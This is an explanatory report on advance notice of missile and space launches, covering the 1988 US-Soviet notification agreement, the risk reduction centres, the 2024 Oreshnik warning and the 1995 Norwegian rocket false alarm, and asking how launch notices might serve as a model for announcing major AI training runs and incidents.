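# Advance notice of missile and space launches, and what it offers as a model for announcing major AI activities

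## Why states announce launches in advance

A pre-launch notification is a message that a government sends to other governments before it launches a missile or a space rocket, saying roughly what it will launch, when, and from where. Governments send these messages mainly to keep a test from looking like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to exchange them for their long-range ballistic missiles, and the United States and Russia still do. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement, as do Russia and China. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) counts 145 states in the Hague Code of Conduct, a wider arrangement that covers both missiles and space rockets.

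Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) launch from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) launch from submarines. Both burn their engines for the first few minutes and then coast most of the way to the target. A space launch vehicle, which is a rocket that carries a payload to space, can look like a ballistic missile early in its flight.

Diplomats class launch notices as confidence-building measures, which make states' activities easier to understand or predict without limiting their weapons. The United Nations calls such measures in outer space "transparency and confidence-building measures", or TCBMs. The US Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) uses a broader label, risk reduction, which also covers crisis hotlines. Risk reduction is less formal than arms control and aims to prevent accidental or inadvertent nuclear war. The difference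 between risk reduction and arms control has mattered more since February 2026, when New START, the treaty that had reduced American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired. Russian officials have since repeated their commitment to launch notification, which never depended on that treaty.

Some of these arrangements bind states under international law. Others are only politically binding, meaning that a government has promised to follow them but nobody can enforce the promise as law. The Hague Code is a politically binding arrangement, not a treaty, so the states that have joined it are called "subscribing states" rather than "parties".

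### What a warning system detects

An early-warning system consists of the satellites and radars that detect launches and estimate where they are heading. The Congressional Budget Office's *Improving Russia's Access to Early-Warning Information* (1998) explains that the satellites' sensors scan the Earth's surface for the heat, or infrared radiation, of a missile's exhaust, and their processors have to distinguish it from backgrounds such as bright sunlight on high clouds. Ground radars detect the missile itself later, once it has climbed above their horizon. The United States uses both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the military calls this "dual phenomenology," which means basing an assessment of an attack on two independent sources that use different physical principles, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not show up in the other.

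Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning takes time. Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) reconstructs the American procedure for a Russian ICBM attack minute by minute. A satellite detects the plume about one minute after launch. By the fourth minute, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, aides bring the president into a conference call, and a briefing on the threat and the possible responses follows at about minute 9. Radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, so the briefing can begin before any radar has detected a missile. The president must choose a response by about minute 17 if American missiles are to leave their silos before the first warheads arrive, between minutes 27 and 30.

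Other estimates are close to Blair's. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) cites analysts who give the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide, and notes that missiles from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the time of missiles launched from Russian territory. Russian leaders may have less time. In *Route to Armageddon*, the physicist Theodore Postol (2022) estimates that their radar would give them seven to eight minutes of warning in total of an American submarine-launched missile, about as long as Blair allows an American president for deliberation alone.

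In those minutes a test can be hard to tell from an attack. A plume of hot gas shows that a large rocket is burning, but not what it carries. A test ICBM is the same missile that would be used in a war, with a dummy payload. Some space launches use these missiles too, which is why the 1991 START treaty, as the U.S. Department of State describes it, required notice of ICBMs and SLBMs even when they were carrying objects into space. Even a small launch could be the start of an attack, since a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could obscure the view of ground radars just before a larger salvo came over the horizon. Russian officers had to consider that possibility in 1995, when a research rocket rose from Norway.

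According to the Congressional Budget Office, human and machine errors raised the alert level of American forces several times in 1979 and 1980, and commanders judged the most serious cases false after checking the raw sensor data. That check would not help much with an alarm caused by a test launch, because the sensors have correctly detected a launch and the officers need to know the reason for it. They can learn that from a message received the day before.

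The remaining doubt is more dangerous if leaders feel they must act on it. A president doesn't have to decide within ten minutes, but the option of launching before incoming warheads destroy missiles and command posts creates pressure to do so. Analysts disagree about that option. Its critics, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War and that a president who had acted on one of them would have started a nuclear war. Its defenders reply that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The record so far supports the defenders, but their argument is less convincing for a strange launch during a confrontation, when forces are already on alert.

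### What a notice is for

States announce launches for three reasons, and each calls for a somewhat different message.

To prevent a false alarm, the message has to reach the other state's warning centre before the launch, but it doesn't have to be public. It should identify the object as a missile or rocket and give the launch place, the time and the expected area of impact, so that officers can match it with what their sensors detect.

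Warnings meant to keep ships and aircraft safe must be public. Governments issue notices to airmen under the rules of the 1944 convention on civil aviation, and radio warnings to mariners under a system that grew out of the convention on safety of life at sea. Both give the area and period of the danger, which is all pilots and captains need to know to stay away. The U.S. Department of State points out that such notices announce "closure areas" and need not identify the hazard, which could be a missile's splashdown or a gunnery exercise. A foreign analyst can often guess from the size and position of the areas that a missile test is coming, but a guess is not reliable enough when the launch could be mistaken for a nuclear attack.

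The remaining purpose is to show restraint. A state that announces a test gives up some surprise and secrecy, because foreign ships and aircraft can wait near the impact area to collect data. China has cited intelligence gathering as one of its reasons for refusing a formal notification agreement with the United States, according to Alberque and colleagues. Accepting that loss is part of what makes an announcement a sign of restraint. The restraint is limited, though, because the state can still test as many missiles as it likes. It may also announce a test to make sure that a rival is watching.

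### What a missing notice means

A small calculation shows how advance notice changes the way observers interpret a launch. The numbers are illustrative, and the assumed chance of attack is far too high to be realistic, since it would mean a nuclear attack about every three years.

Suppose that the chance of an attack today is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a test launch is 1 in 100. Tests are then ten times as common as attacks. An officer who sees one launch, and knows nothing else about it, should put the probability that it is an attack at 1 in 11, or about 9%. Now suppose that states announce 99% of their tests, and that an attacker disguises 1% of attacks with a false notice. Over 100,000 such days there would be 1,000 tests and 100 attacks, divided like this:

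| | Tests | Attacks | Probability that a launch is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a notice | 990 | 1 | 1 in 991, about 0.1% |
| Without a notice | 10 | 99 | 99 in 109, about 91% |
| All launches | 1,000 | 100 | 100 in 1,100, about 9% |

The probability that a launch is an attack falls from 9% to 0.1% if it was announced and rises to 91% if it was not, even though the sensor data are the same in both cases. As the notification system becomes more reliable, its users come to expect a notice more strongly, so a launch without one becomes more alarming.

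The ten unannounced tests are therefore the weak point. A clerk may have forgotten to forward the message, or a launch crew may have changed the date without telling anyone. Such a test now looks like an attack, whereas before the system existed it would have been one of many puzzling launches. Notices therefore have to reach the receiving office reliably, and that office has to pass them on reliably to the officers watching the screens. Even then, a notification system may not make things safer, because added complexity brings new ways to fail. The Congressional Budget Office mentions a similar worry about sensors, citing a study of nuclear weapons accidents that found that adding warning systems does not necessarily increase safety.

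Announcing fewer tests would not solve the problem. If states announced only half of their tests, the probability that an unannounced launch was an attack would drop to about 17%, but 500 tests would go unannounced instead of ten.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal, and one is that attackers would rarely disguise an attack as an announced launch. If they disguised half of their attacks, the probability that an announced launch was an attack would be nearly 5%, and the notice would be much less reassuring. There is some reason to think disguise would be rare, at least for a large attack, because a notice about one missile from one test range cannot explain hundreds of missiles rising from silos and submarines. A notice could more easily disguise a single missile meant to blind radars, so officers have reason to keep watching an announced launch.

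The other assumption is the daily chance of attack. If it is 1 in a million and everything else stays the same, the probability that an unannounced launch is an attack is only about 1%. In calm times, then, a lost message would probably cause little more than some anxious telephone calls. In a crisis, leaders think an attack is much more likely, and the same lost message could push their estimate towards the 91% in the table. So a notification system needs to be most dependable when relations are worst, which is also when governments are most tempted to stop talking to each other.

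### The agreements before 1988

American and Soviet negotiators agreed on launch notices piecemeal during the arms talks of the 1970s. The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 required each side to announce planned missile launches that would extend beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. This covered the flights most likely to cause alarm, but not tests that ended inside the launching state or flew out to sea in another direction. Each side also had to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of signs of interference with its warning systems. France and Britain later signed similar agreements with Moscow, but Alberque and colleagues note that neither required launch announcements.

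The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) traces the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 to repeated harassment between the U.S. and Soviet fleets and their aircraft, which led Washington to propose talks in April 1968. The heads of the two naval services signed the agreement in Moscow. It required each side to issue notices to airmen and mariners, three to five days ahead, of actions that would endanger ships or aircraft on or over the high seas. A missile coming down in international waters is such an action, so many ocean tests required notice for the first time. But these were ordinary public warnings, and the government issuing one did not have to mention a missile.

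SALT II, the strategic arms treaty that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, would have gone further. Article XVI, as reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, would have required each side to announce every planned ICBM launch "well in advance", except for single launches that stayed within national territory. Launching two or more missiles at once required notice wherever they were going, presumably because a salvo looks more like the start of a war than one missile does. The article mentions only ICBMs, and the U.S. Department of State confirms that it did not cover submarine launches, although Alberque and colleagues describe it as covering SLBMs too. The requirement never took effect, because Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.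 Some launches therefore still required no notice until the 1988 agreement covered every ICBM and SLBM launch. Notices under that agreement went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange arms control messages.

### The question about AI

In the comparison with artificial intelligence (AI), a frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. A training run is the computation that produces a model, often over weeks or months. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, each counted as one FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty applies, such as notification. An AI notice is any message in which a state or developer announces an AI activity or incident to another government.

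The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents, so it is now a practical question how far launch notices can serve as a model for announcing large training runs, deployments, tests and incidents. A missile launch is brief, and other states can detect it themselves and may mistake it for an attack within minutes. It is much less clear what another government would detect of a training run, or what it might mistake the run for.

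## The 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union

The accords of the 1970s left some missile launches unannounced. In a speech in Berlin in June 1982, Ronald Reagan promised new proposals, which he presented on 22 November. According to Alberque and colleagues, they included advance notice by both governments of every test of an ICBM, an SLBM or a land-based intermediate-range missile, regardless of its direction. Soviet negotiators would not consider such measures separately from a finished treaty on strategic arms. After December 1983, during the dispute over intermediate-range missiles in Europe, they also refused to schedule more talks on that treaty, which later became START.

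Negotiations resumed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. By the spring of 1988 START was still unfinished, but the American and Soviet wording for its draft passage on launch notices was very similar. According to a White House statement in the collection of the Reagan Library (1988), the American side proposed at the foreign ministers' meeting in Geneva in mid-May that the two countries take this passage out of START and agree on it at once. The Soviet side accepted on 29 May and handed over a draft much like the American one. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in Moscow two days later.

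START itself took three more years to negotiate. It expired in December 2009, more than a year before its successor, New START, entered into force. If the launch notice requirement had remained part of START, it could have lapsed when the treaty expired.

### The centres in Washington and Moscow

The American channel for these notices was the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the State Department says started on 1 April 1988, two months before the agreement.

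In 1983, a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed nuclear risk reduction centres with a much broader role than the two governments later agreed to. Their staff would have watched for any event that might lead to a nuclear incident, kept in touch during acts of nuclear terrorism, and discussed each side's doctrine and forces. The agreement signed in September 1987 created centres that only exchange messages. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) gives conflicting accounts of who narrowed the plan. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration did so to keep Congress from influencing the negotiations. But according to CIA reports on the talks, the American delegation suggested several roles for the centres, and the Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear one.

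The 1987 agreement, which the American diplomat Max Friedersdorf (1988) reproduced in *Letter Dated 8 March 1988*, leaves staffing to each government but specifies the equipment in detail. Two satellite circuits, one on the international Intelsat system and the other on the Soviet Statsionar system, were to connect identical fax machines at 4,800 bits per second. Encryption devices combined each message with random data from 5¼-inch floppy disks, and each side supplied the other with keys through its embassy. Operators could also type to each other over the same link to coordinate a transmission. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side translated the messages it received. Representatives of the centres had to meet at least once a year, and the centres' messages were confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise.

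The American centre belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the Ministry of Defence. An American notice therefore goes directly to the ministry that runs Russia's warning system, while the State Department has to forward a Russian notice to the Pentagon.

In Washington, officers work in three eight-hour shifts. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* states that one officer on duty must always be qualified in Russian, and that officers follow written procedures for incoming and outgoing notices. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the two centres test the line every two hours, with a person at each end. In 2004 the centres began sending watch officers to visit each other, as Johnson (2004) reported in *U.S., Russian Nuclear Risk Watch Officers Begin Exchange Program*.

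Launch notices are a small part of the messages the American centre handles. In its first year it exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow under the launch agreement and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It later took on notices about conventional forces, chemical weapons and, from 2013, cyber incidents, and it now serves 13 treaties and agreements with more than 50 partners. The extra work probably helps keep the launch notices reliable, because operators would get little practice on a line that carried only a few messages a year, and a fault could go unnoticed for months.

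The 1987 agreement also lets either side send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centres to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov treat this message as evidence that the centres reduce risk, though they acknowledge there is little public evidence of what the centres have prevented. Gottemoeller negotiated New START for the United States and is not a neutral judge of the centres, but the 2001 message is a fairly good example of their use, because Russian sensors could have picked up signs of the alert and the usual military channel had failed.

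### The six articles

The agreement's text, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), is about a page long.

Article I requires each side to notify the other, through the centres, at least 24 hours before "any launch" of an ICBM or SLBM. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The word "any" removed the exceptions in the earlier agreements.

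Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. If the launching side postpones the launch within those four days or cancels it, it does not have to send another notice. Bad weather and technical faults often delay tests, and requiring a correction each time would create more messages that someone could forget to send. However, the other side knows the launch date only to within four days, and its officers may spend that time waiting for a launch that has been cancelled. The exemption covers only postponement and cancellation, so a side that moved the impact area would presumably have to send a new notice.

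Under Article III, the notice for a launch from land names the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, it gives only a general area, which can be a body of water such as a sea or bay, or one quadrant of an ocean. A quadrant of the Pacific is about 40 million square kilometres, more than twice the size of Russia. The vagueness protects the submarine, whose safety depends on remaining hidden, but it makes the notice much less useful for identifying a particular launch.

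Every notice must give geographic coordinates for the impact area, using either its corners or the centre and radius of a circle. The launching side decides how large to make the area, and the agreement sets no maximum. The main restraint is the launching side's own interest in having the other side recognise the test.

Article IV provides for consultations "as mutually agreed" about how the agreement is working and how to amend it. The agreement creates no standing commission and sets no deadline for answering a complaint. Article V leaves duties under other agreements unchanged, so the 1971 and 1972 rules continue to apply. Article VI put the agreement into force on the day of signature, without a ratification vote, and set no end date. Either side may withdraw with 12 months' written notice, so neither can lawfully leave in the middle of a short crisis.

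The agreement prescribes no form for the message. New START later did, and the Defense Department has published it. A completed form might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned date of launch | 10 June 2025 |
| Launch area | Vandenberg |
| Impact area of the re-entry vehicles | Circle with a radius of 60 km, centred on 9°00′ N, 167°40′ E |
| Single launch or more than one | Single launch |
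| Telemetry frequencies, if applicable | 2,250 MHz, with the type of modulation |
| Remarks | None |

Re-entry vehicles are the cones that carry warheads, or dummy warheads in a test, back through the atmosphere. Each notice also has a serial number so later messages can refer to it. The form has no field for the hour of launch or the type of missile, and the 1988 text requires neither.

### From the test range to the warning officers

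Suppose the US Air Force plans to test a Minuteman III, its land-based ICBM, from Vandenberg in California. According to a US Air Force instruction from the START period, the unit and its major command each processed the launch notice as a numbered form, automatically or by hand, before a central node handled it. The State Department's centre sends the notice to Moscow in English, and the Russian centre translates it. The notice must still reach the officers who watch the satellites and radars, and little is public about how the Russian ministry passes it on.

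More is known about how Washington handles the notices it receives. When Russia announces a test, a communications officer at the centre receives the message and passes it to a watch officer, who translates it and drafts a cable. After a quick review, the cable goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and to other recipients. If a satellite later detects a launch plume, officers can check whether the place, date and heading match the notice. A match gives them an innocent explanation before anyone has to alert the president.

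Senior officials do not have to approve each notice, because the governments agreed on the content and format in advance. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the notices "in essence preauthorized". This matters most during a political quarrel, when an official who had to ask permission to send a notice might wait days for an answer. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also suggest measuring how quickly the centres translate and forward routine messages. This would be useful because a notice can reach the centre a day early and still reach the warning post too late.

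### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement covers only ICBMs and SLBMs. Reagan's 1982 proposal had also included intermediate-range missiles, but by May 1988 their absence mattered little, because the December 1987 treaty had banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. That treaty ended in 2019, so both countries may now build and test such missiles again, and the 1988 agreement does not require them to announce the launches.

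The agreement also does not cover cruise missiles, missile-defence interceptors, or space rockets that are not converted ICBMs or SLBMs. A joint warning centre that the United States and Russia planned between 1998 and 2000 would have covered more of these launches, but it never opened. Other countries receive no notice under the agreement, even if the missile comes down near them.

The agreement doesn't provide for inspections or require a report after the launch. Each side checks the other with its own satellites and radars, which are enough to detect an unannounced launch. An ICBM launch is very hard to hide from an early-warning satellite, so a state that failed to announce one would expect the other to know. However, sensors cannot confirm in advance that an announced missile carries a dummy warhead. For that, the receiving side has to rely on circumstances such as a familiar test range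 and a single missile flying towards an empty stretch of ocean.

### Bomber exercises and the START rules

Major strategic exercises could also look like the start of a war, and in September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, the two governments agreed to announce them as well. Alberque and colleagues explain that each side must give at least 14 days' notice, through the centres, of one exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. The longer notice suits an activity that takes weeks to prepare. New START's form for such an exercise had fields for the air bases involved and the starting time, which are more exact than anything in a launch notice. But because each government has to announce only one exercise a year, it can hold others without notice.

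START, which the two governments signed in July 1991, expressly covered missiles that carried objects into space, although the phrase "any launch" in the 1988 text arguably covered these already. START also required the launch notice to list the radio frequencies on which the missile would transmit telemetry (measurements of its performance in flight), the type of modulation, and whether the test would conceal the data by encrypting them or recording them in a recoverable capsule. Alberque and colleagues include the missile's type in the required information, but the treaty's protocol does not require it in this notice. Telemetry helped each side check that the other's missiles stayed within the treaty's limits, and monitoring stations needed to know which frequencies to record, so the additions served verification and had little to do with false alarms.

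START also let a side suspend the treaty's other notices in a crisis, during an "operational dispersal" that moved its forces out of their bases to protect them. The duty to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement continued even then, according to the official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. Suspending the other notices let a government under threat hide where its weapons were, which can make mobile launchers safer from attack, whereas an unexplained launch at such a time endangers both sides.

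### The record up to the suspension of New START

Published statistics do not show how many notices the two governments have exchanged under the 1988 agreement. Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained figures for 2017 to 2022 from the director of the American centre. Their table lists 7,669 outgoing and 5,223 incoming notices under New START and has nine lines for other arrangements, but none for launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Some launch notices may be included in the New START figures, since that treaty had its own launch form, but most New START messages concerned other things, such as the movement of weapons.

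Secrecy explains at least part of the gap. An annex to START, which appears in the State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), allowed governments to publish some notices after three months but barred them from publishing others at all, including notices of flight tests.

Individual notices become public when an official confirms them. In April 2022, two months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia tested a new long-range missile. BOL News (2022) reported that two American officials confirmed advance notice of the test, and the Pentagon's press secretary said that it "was not a surprise". This is good evidence because the United States received the notice and had no reason to flatter Moscow. That spring, the United States went beyond giving notice and postponed one of its own ICBM tests after Vladimir Putin put Russian nuclear forces on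 a "special duty regime".

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the notices that the treaty required. The State Department complained in its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) that this removed a principal source of information on how Russia was eliminating and converting its strategic weapons. The United States kept sending its own New START notices for some months, hoping Russia would return to the treaty. On 1 June 2023 it stopped sending many of them, including those on the locations of missiles and launchers, as Reuters reported in *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). The United States also stopped supplying telemetry.

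Both governments chose to keep giving launch notices while they abandoned much larger duties. Inside Defense reported that the United States would continue to announce ICBM and SLBM launches under the 1988 agreement and exercises under the 1989 one. Russia's foreign ministry said in October 2023 that Russia was also still sending launch notices. Each government was describing its own conduct, so these statements are weaker evidence than the American confirmation of April 2022, but neither government publicly contradicted the other.

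### The Oreshnik strike

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, with a non-nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Pentagon spokesperson Sabrina Singh said Russia had told the United States "briefly before the launch through nuclear risk reduction channels", according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*.

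The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia sent the warning 30 minutes before the Oreshnik launch. In TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*, he argued that Russia had no duty to send it because the Oreshnik is not an intercontinental missile. The text of the 1988 agreement supports him on that point, so the 24-hour rule did not apply and the episode shows neither compliance nor a breach.

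Peskov also described the warning as automatic. This is hard to accept in full, because no sensor can detect a launch half an hour before it happens. Someone had to enter the launch into the system, even if the system then sent the message automatically. Two days later, Peskov called the warning "a responsible move" (TASS, *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*), which sounds more like a description of a deliberate choice.

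Every earlier example here concerned a test or an alert, but this notice preceded an attack. A full day's warning could have helped Ukraine prepare, since the United States was sharing intelligence with it. Semafor's *Russia informed US of incoming ballistic missile attack on Ukraine* reports that American officials had already briefed Ukraine and other allies in the preceding days about the possible use of such a missile. Half an hour was enough for Russia's narrower purpose, presumably to keep American officers from mistaking the launch for a nuclear strike, though Russia may also have wanted the United States to watch.

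### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. On 3 March the United States tested a Minuteman III with two re-entry vehicles, and Russia's first official response was that "notification channels are working", according to C4Defence's *First Statement from Russia on the U.S. Minuteman III Test Launch* (2026). Russia was commenting as the recipient of notice about a particular launch, but it did not say that the notice arrived on time and was accurate.

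The April 2025 edition of the State Department's annual compliance report, quoted by Alberque and colleagues, says that the launch and exercise agreements "remain in force independent of New START". That statement describes the agreements' legal status but does not show that Russia sent every notice. It was also published ten months before New START expired. In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues wrote that one piece of evidence would be whether the next edition, due in April 2026, still mentioned the launch agreement.

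Their conclusion that both sides have continued to comply since February 2026 rests explicitly on the lack of accusations. Their broader judgement that implementation has been solid since 1988, with no reported disruptions, largely rests on this too. The lack of accusations is some evidence of compliance, because each side can see the other's launches, and the United States has publicly accused Russia of violating New START, so it would probably have mentioned a missing launch notice too. It is weaker evidence that there were no smaller failures. If a notice arrived six hours late or gave the wrong impact area, the two centres could settle the problem without anyone outside hearing of it.

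The United States has also tried to extend the practice. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, proposed launch notices among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of them nuclear powers. The Trump administration has made a similar proposal, but the State Department said in May 2026 that the proposal had not yet gained consensus. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The part of their statement that the Congressional Research Service quotes does not mention launch notices.

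## Two failures of notice: Norway's rocket in 1995 and India's missile in 2022

The 1988 agreement covers only American and Russian long-range missiles, but other countries' rockets can also set off a warning system. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian officers took it for a possible missile attack, although Norway had announced the launch five weeks earlier.

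### The letter from Oslo

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to the heads of the foreign embassies in Oslo to say that scientists would launch two small weather rockets and a four-stage Black Brant XII from the Andøya range between 15 January and 10 February. The launches could happen on any day in that period between 5 a.m. and noon, depending on scientific conditions. The ministry gave coordinates for the areas where the stages would fall. The largest area, for the last stage of the Black Brant, reached up to 325 nautical miles (about 600 km) from a point in the Arctic Ocean and included the North Pole. The ministry asked the embassies to inform their national authorities and said that no reply was needed.

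In some respects Norway's notice went beyond what the 1988 agreement requires. It gave the type of rocket and the hours of the day, and it came weeks ahead. But a notice under the 1988 agreement is valid for four days, while Norway's covered 27 mornings, so an officer reading it could not have known which morning to expect the rocket. The letter also gave no peak altitude, and it addressed the list of impact areas to "seagoing traffic".

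The missing altitude mattered because the Black Brant XII was bigger than any scientific rocket Norway had launched before. David Hoffman of the Washington Post reported 607 such launches since 1962, in an investigation reprinted in *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate (Roberts, 1998). According to Hoffman, notices of earlier launches had reached the Russian radar crews, but the notice for this one was lost in the bureaucracy.

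Nobody has established publicly where the notice stopped. An unnamed Russian general later blamed the foreign ministry, saying its officials had read the letter literally and told sailors but not the armed forces about the rocket. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received the notice (*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025). It is also possible that some office registered the letter and nobody noticed that this rocket would be much larger than the hundreds before it.

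If the general was right, the form of the letter contributed to the failure. Norway had used one letter both to warn ships and to send the only message that could have prevented a false alarm, and an official who read it as a shipping warning sent it to the people responsible for ships. Since the embassies did not have to reply, Norway could not tell where the letter had gone.

### What the radar crews saw

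The rocket left Andøya at 7:24 a.m. local time. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 km, which, according to Podvig, brought it into view of the early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. The last stage burned out after 93 seconds, and the payload coasted on nearly straight up.

Soon afterwards, Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, said the duty officer had reported a ballistic missile of unknown type and target coming from Norwegian territory. He said the rocket could have flown 3,500 km on a flatter path. Moscow is only about 1,850 km from Andøya. Sokolov added that early in flight a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile "look practically the same".

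The officers had more specific reasons for alarm. Theodore Postol told Hoffman that the rocket might have looked like a multistage missile from an American Trident submarine. It had also come from a region that Soviet planners considered a likely corridor for an attack, and a missile from there could have hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. Even a single missile could have been part of an attack, because it could have been meant to blind the radars. The officers couldn't rely on satellites to check the radar, because Russia's satellites monitored American missile fields on land but did not fully cover the oceans.

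The most detailed account of the next few minutes is from Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the briefcases that Russian leaders can use to authorise a nuclear strike. In the article that Roberts reprinted, Devyanin said the radar operators knew they could be reprimanded for raising a false alarm. But they also remembered 1987, when a young German flew a small plane through the Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty, who also did not want to be blamed for a disaster, passed the report upwards.

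According to Devyanin, the alert then reached all three briefcases, which were with President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men talked by telephone and followed the rocket on their terminals until it was clear that it was not heading for Russia. It came down in the sea about 24 minutes after launch.

### A near miss or an empty alarm

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the 1995 incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Wright (2015) wrote in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that the experiment led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack on the United States. The arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote in a 2013 book that "we believe" senior officers advised Yeltsin to launch. *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) collects Western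 and Russian accounts, including Cirincione's, but neither Yeltsin nor the Russian officers it quotes mention such advice.

The best evidence for the near-miss view is Yeltsin's statement. The day after the launch, he said that he had used his briefcase for the first time, had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals, and had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". But people who accept this disagree about what followed. Bruce Blair told Hoffman that a signal went out to the strategic forces to raise their readiness. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alarm reached the briefcase but reportedly never the launch crews. R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that Russia had gone on "some sort of" alert, though not a full one.

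Yeltsin also had a reason to exaggerate. Two days after the launch, the Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested that the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military power and that Yeltsin mentioned the briefcase to repair it. Izvestia later reported another motive, from within the armed forces. There was a proposal to put the missile defence troops under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, and the alarm gave those troops a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were.

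Podvig doubts that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day. That evidence is weak because it comes from a private message Blair sent Podvig in 2014, although Blair was unlikely to play the alarm down. The Russian news agency Interfax added to the confusion on the day of the launch by reporting that Russia's missile defences had shot the rocket down. There were no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

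Podvig has a stronger argument, which holds however far the alarm got. In peacetime, Russian forces physically cannot carry out a launch order. Leaders must first issue a preliminary command that opens the channels for it, and the standard procedure is then to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Even with the briefcase open, Yeltsin could only have issued the preliminary command, and no account of the day suggests that he did. In 2020 Podvig rated the danger of the incident at 3 out of 10.

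Earlier alarms support him. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China set off a real alarm, which reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the procedure for retaliation.

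A procedure is only a partial safeguard, though, because leaders can depart from it. Podvig argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) that Russia could not rely on early warning to launch its missiles in peacetime, but nothing would stop its leaders from trying to launch on warning. Russia's published nuclear doctrine has mentioned that option since 2020. Postol was struck in 1995 by how alert the forces were when there was no crisis, and asked what the same alarm would have been like during one.

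Podvig's account of the danger that morning is the more convincing one. It is much less certain whether Yeltsin knew of the rocket while it was in the air, since Russia has never officially disclosed the details, as Podvig (2005) pointed out in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*. The Russian armed forces maintained that their system had worked as intended and stopped the alarm in time. That may be true, but a letter giving notice of the launch, written five weeks earlier, should have prevented the alarm.

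Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards. In January 1999 it launched a similar rocket, again with notice to Russia. A spokesman for Russia's Strategic Missile Force announced that the sensors had detected the launch and confirmed that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*. The notice was probably not the only reason for the calm response, because Russian radar officers must have heard about the 1995 incident by then.

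### A joint warning centre in Moscow

The alarm increased American and Russian interest in going beyond the 1988 agreement. In September 1998 Yeltsin and Bill Clinton promised in a joint statement to give each other continuous information on missile and space launches that their early-warning systems detected. They also raised the possibility of a centre where American and Russian officers would work together.

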